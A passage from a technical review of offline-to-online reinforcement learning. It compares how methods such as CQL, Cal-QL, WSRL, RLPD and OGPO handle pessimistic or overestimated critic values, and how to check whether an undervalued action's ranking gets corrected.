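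Bootstrapping made the passive agent's errors larger but wasn't the main cause of its poor play. When the passive agent used the active agent's value estimates as its targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still played badly in most games. Its performance also collapsed when it learned directly from observed returns, without bootstrapping. It predicted the returns of common actions well but made large errors on rare ones, and overestimating a few of those rare actions was enough to make it play badly.

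The more often the active agent chose actions at random, the better the passive agent did relative to it. Randomness in the game, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, made no substantial difference. It made the outcomes more varied but didn't add the missing actions to the data. A larger replay buffer helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the decline.

Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play and fill separate buffers, then mixed some of the passive agent's own data into its training. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when the passive agent's own data made up 10% to 20% of its training data, and disappeared when it made up half.

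This is good evidence that an agent should act while it learns from data collected by another policy, but weaker evidence about undervalued actions. An agent's own data correct overestimates, which caused most of the harm here, but as Ostrovski and colleagues point out, correcting underestimates requires exploration. Their agents did make some random choices, but the experiment measured game scores, not whether a particular low estimate recovered.

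### Moving a pessimistic critic into online training

Developers often train an agent on a fixed dataset first and then continue training it online, where it collects new data. If the first stage used conservative Q-learning (CQL), the critic's estimates are low by design when online training begins. Online experience should correct these estimates, but the correction can damage a good policy.

Nakamoto and colleagues tracked this process on a simulated task in which a robot picks up and places an object while another object serves as a distraction. After training on the dataset, CQL reached about half of the maximum score. Its performance dropped when online training began and took many trials to recover. During the recovery, the critic's estimates rose substantially, from far too low to roughly the right range.

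The policy gets worse because every real result looks good next to estimates that are all too low. Suppose the safe action is worth 0.5 and the bad action −0.5, but a pessimistic critic estimates them at −2 and −3. The agent tries the bad action and receives −0.5. If the bad action's estimate rises close to −0.5 before the agent has corrected the safe action's estimate, the bad action looks better and the agent switches to it.

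*Cal-QL* reduces the problem by keeping the estimates above the value of a reference policy. It did better than earlier methods on nine of eleven tasks. During online training, it still mixes the old dataset into each batch, which matters a great deal.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested what happens when online training doesn't include the old data. On a task where a simulated robot arm works through several jobs in a kitchen, CQL's success rate fell to nearly 0% at the start of online training and didn't recover. The same happened to IQL, another standard offline method. Cal-QL's success rate also dropped at first, and although it recovered, it hardly rose above its original level. CQL and IQL both worked as intended when the old data was included.

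Zhou and colleagues call the cause a "downward spiral". When the agent starts acting, it encounters situations and tries actions that the dataset didn't cover, for which the critic's estimates are very low. Bootstrapping then passes these low values back to the actions that led there. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a situation that is worth 0.6 but that the critic values at −4.3. With a discount of 0.99, the action's training target is −4.26 instead of about 0.59. If CQL's penalty stays on, it also pushes the estimates of untried actions down further. By the time the values recover, the policy has lost what it learned from the dataset.

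The usual measure of training error may not reveal this. As Zhou and colleagues reduced the share of old data in each batch from 25% to zero, the critic's errors on the old dataset grew, but its errors on the new data remained small. A developer who stops training on the old data should therefore keep some of it to check the critic.

### The warm-up remedy

Zhou and colleagues propose WSRL, which keeps the trained policy frozen for the first 5,000 online steps and stores the results as warm-up data. It then discards the old dataset and trains the policy and critic with soft actor-critic (SAC), without CQL's penalty. Because the warm-up data resemble the old dataset, the critic's estimates for them are less pessimistic, and training on them adjusts the values before the spiral can start.

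WSRL learned faster and reached higher final performance than the other methods that didn't keep old data on most of the seven main tasks, and it often outperformed methods that did keep it. In a test on a real robot, which had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes, the original policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, WSRL succeeded in all 20.

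A brief dip in performance remained. Freezing the policy for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic kept learning didn't prevent it. A warm-up of only 1,000 steps sometimes led to unstable or worse results, while 20,000 steps slowed learning on one kitchen task.

The old policy collects the warm-up data, so the data contain few tries of an action it avoids. If that policy takes the risky action 1% of the time, 5,000 steps contain about 50 tries of it. At 0.1% they contain about five, and if the policy is greedy they contain none. Zhou and colleagues also tried filling the buffer with random actions, which would include more of what the policy avoids. On the two kitchen tasks they tested, this was hardly better than no warm-up. Random movements probably seldom reach the situations that matter in a long task. To correct one action's estimate, a developer can keep the ordinary warm-up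 and add forced tries of that action from situations the policy normally reaches.

The later training is also somewhat pessimistic. On most tasks, WSRL picks two of its ten critics at random and uses the lower estimate in the training target. This is much milder than CQL's penalty, but it still tends to undervalue rarely tried actions the most.

### Starting afresh with old data in the buffer

Another option is to discard the pessimistic critic and keep the data. RLPD, a method from Ball and colleagues, starts with untrained networks and acts online from the beginning. Half of each training batch comes from the old dataset and half from the agent's new experience. On some tasks it did 2.5 times as well as earlier methods, and it worked both with a few expert demonstrations and with large amounts of mediocre data.

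To limit overestimates of untried actions without lowering them on purpose, RLPD uses layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. The size of every value estimate then stays below the size of the weights in the last layer:

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

This limits extreme estimates in both directions without specifically penalizing untried actions. Ball and colleagues prefer it because such a penalty would discourage the agent from exploring actions that may be valuable. They also advise developers to check for each task whether using the lower of two critics' estimates helps, because it can be too conservative.

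Zhou and colleagues found that RLPD learned faster than *Cal-QL* with retained data on three tasks, even though RLPD started training from scratch. WSRL did better than RLPD in their comparison. On the robot task, a method that builds on RLPD had no successes in 20 attempts after 50 minutes, although it had the same previously collected data.

A fresh start removes a low estimate but not the results that caused it. Suppose the old log has 10,000 choices, of which 1% are risky ones from a time when the risky action won only 20%. The action now wins 80%, and the agent tries it on 5% of its new steps because it chooses at random 10% of the time. If the agent stores a separate value for each action and trains on half old and half new data, the estimate settles near

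(1% × −0.6 + 5% × 0.6) / (1% + 5%) = 0.4

This is below the safe action's 0.5, so the agent keeps avoiding the better action. More new data don't help, because the shares of old and new data stay the same. Sampling evenly from one combined buffer would give −0.2 after the first 1,000 new steps, which is worse, but the old results would gradually lose weight. The estimate would pass 0.5 after about 1,100 new tries, or 22,000 steps. A fixed half-and-half mix protects the agent from forgetting, but it also keeps an outdated penalty in the estimate indefinitely. The developer can remove the outdated results for that action or reduce the old half over time.

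### More critics, and errors in both directions

Wang, White and White (2025) show in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* why removing pessimism from the first stage isn't always safe, even if that pessimism causes trouble later. An offline method can control its value estimates in situations the dataset contains, but its estimates in other situations may be far too high. An agent that reaches an overestimated situation once will pass the high value back to the action that led there and start taking that action more often. When the researchers switched from a cautious offline method to SAC, agents that had started out nearly optimal often dropped to near-random performance before recovering.

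They also tried using several critics at once to keep the estimates low in unfamiliar situations. This could prevent the dip, but it often prevented learning as well. When the training targets came from the lowest of ten critics' estimates, performance on two of three simulated robots dropped quickly and didn't return to its original level within 700,000 steps. With two critics, performance also dipped severely, but the agents learned faster and ended with better policies. On the third robot, more critics helped. Adding pessimism helps only up to a point, since Wang and colleagues found that online training went best when the estimates were close to the true returns.

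In their own method, the old policy controls the first part of each episode and a newly trained policy controls the rest. The new policy's part grows only while the estimated performance of the combination is at least as good as the old policy's. This greatly reduced the dip while still allowing the agent to improve. But it also delays testing actions that the agent would take early in an episode. With a nearly optimal starting policy on one robot, the new policy controlled fewer than 100 of 1,000 steps even at the end. The old policy could still learn, but its update gives no probability to actions missing from the data.

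In *OGPO*, Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) found that a single critic's estimates swung between too high and too low. They train robot policies that build each action gradually out of random noise. At early, middle and late points in training, they ran 32 episodes and compared the critic's estimates with the robot's actual returns. They also report, as an informal observation, that neither warm-start methods nor pessimistic critics were enough to prevent the dip in their setting.

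Their remedy changes only how the policy uses the critics. Each critic estimates an action's advantage over other actions the policy might take in the same situation. If all the estimates have the same sign, the policy uses the one closest to zero. If the signs differ, it uses 0, so its preference for that action doesn't change. For example, estimates of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.1, while estimates of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 give 0. This sharply reduced the dip, and the critics' estimates later came closer to the true returns.

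For a penalized action, the rule prevents a further decline when the critics disagree. It does not prevent one when all the critics learned from the same unlucky result, because they will all give the action a negative advantage. The rule also applies only to actions the policy still proposes.

### Correcting the scale and correcting the ranking

Patil and colleagues argue for working with advantages because an error that shifts all the values in a situation by the same amount is less harmful than an error in how the actions compare. This distinction also matters for reading the other studies. Suppose a critic estimates the safe action at −2 and the risky one at −3.5, and online training then raises both by 2.5, to 0.5 and −1. The safe action's estimate is now exactly right, and so are nearly all the critic's predictions about the agent's usual behavior. But the safe action, which is worse,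 is still estimated 1.5 higher than the risky one, so a greedy agent makes the same choice as before.

Most remedies in this area correct the scale of the estimates. *Cal-QL*, for instance, defines a critic as calibrated if the average of its estimates, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, is at least as high as the value of the reference policy. In the earlier CQL example, the safe action's estimate was 0.55 and the risky one's was −4.3. For a policy that takes the risky action 1% of the time, these average 0.501, exactly the value of the logged policy. The critic therefore counts as calibrated although its estimate for the better action is 4.9 too low. *Cal-QL*'s training rule is stricter than its definition, but it sets the same floor for every action, so it gives no information about which action is better.

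None of the neural-network studies above measured whether an agent learned to rank a particular undervalued action correctly. Nakamoto and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tracked average values and task performance. Ostrovski and colleagues counted how often two agents preferred different actions, but not which agent was right. Patil and colleagues' comparison with real returns covers only the actions their policies took, which excludes avoided actions. Better performance after any of these methods could therefore come entirely from improvements in other actions.

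The bandit theorem comes closest because it covers the correction of a single low estimate. A greedy learner's total loss can stay below a constant only if the learner eventually ranks the best action first. The theorem applies only if the learner keeps a separate average for each action, the rewards don't change, and a partner keeps trying the best action.

A developer can check whether outside data have corrected a neural network's ranking of the actions by choosing a fixed set of situations in which the agent avoids the penalized action. In each situation, the developer records the gap between the critic's estimates for the avoided and preferred actions, before and after adding the data. The developer then forces the agent to try both actions from the same situations to measure what the gap should be.
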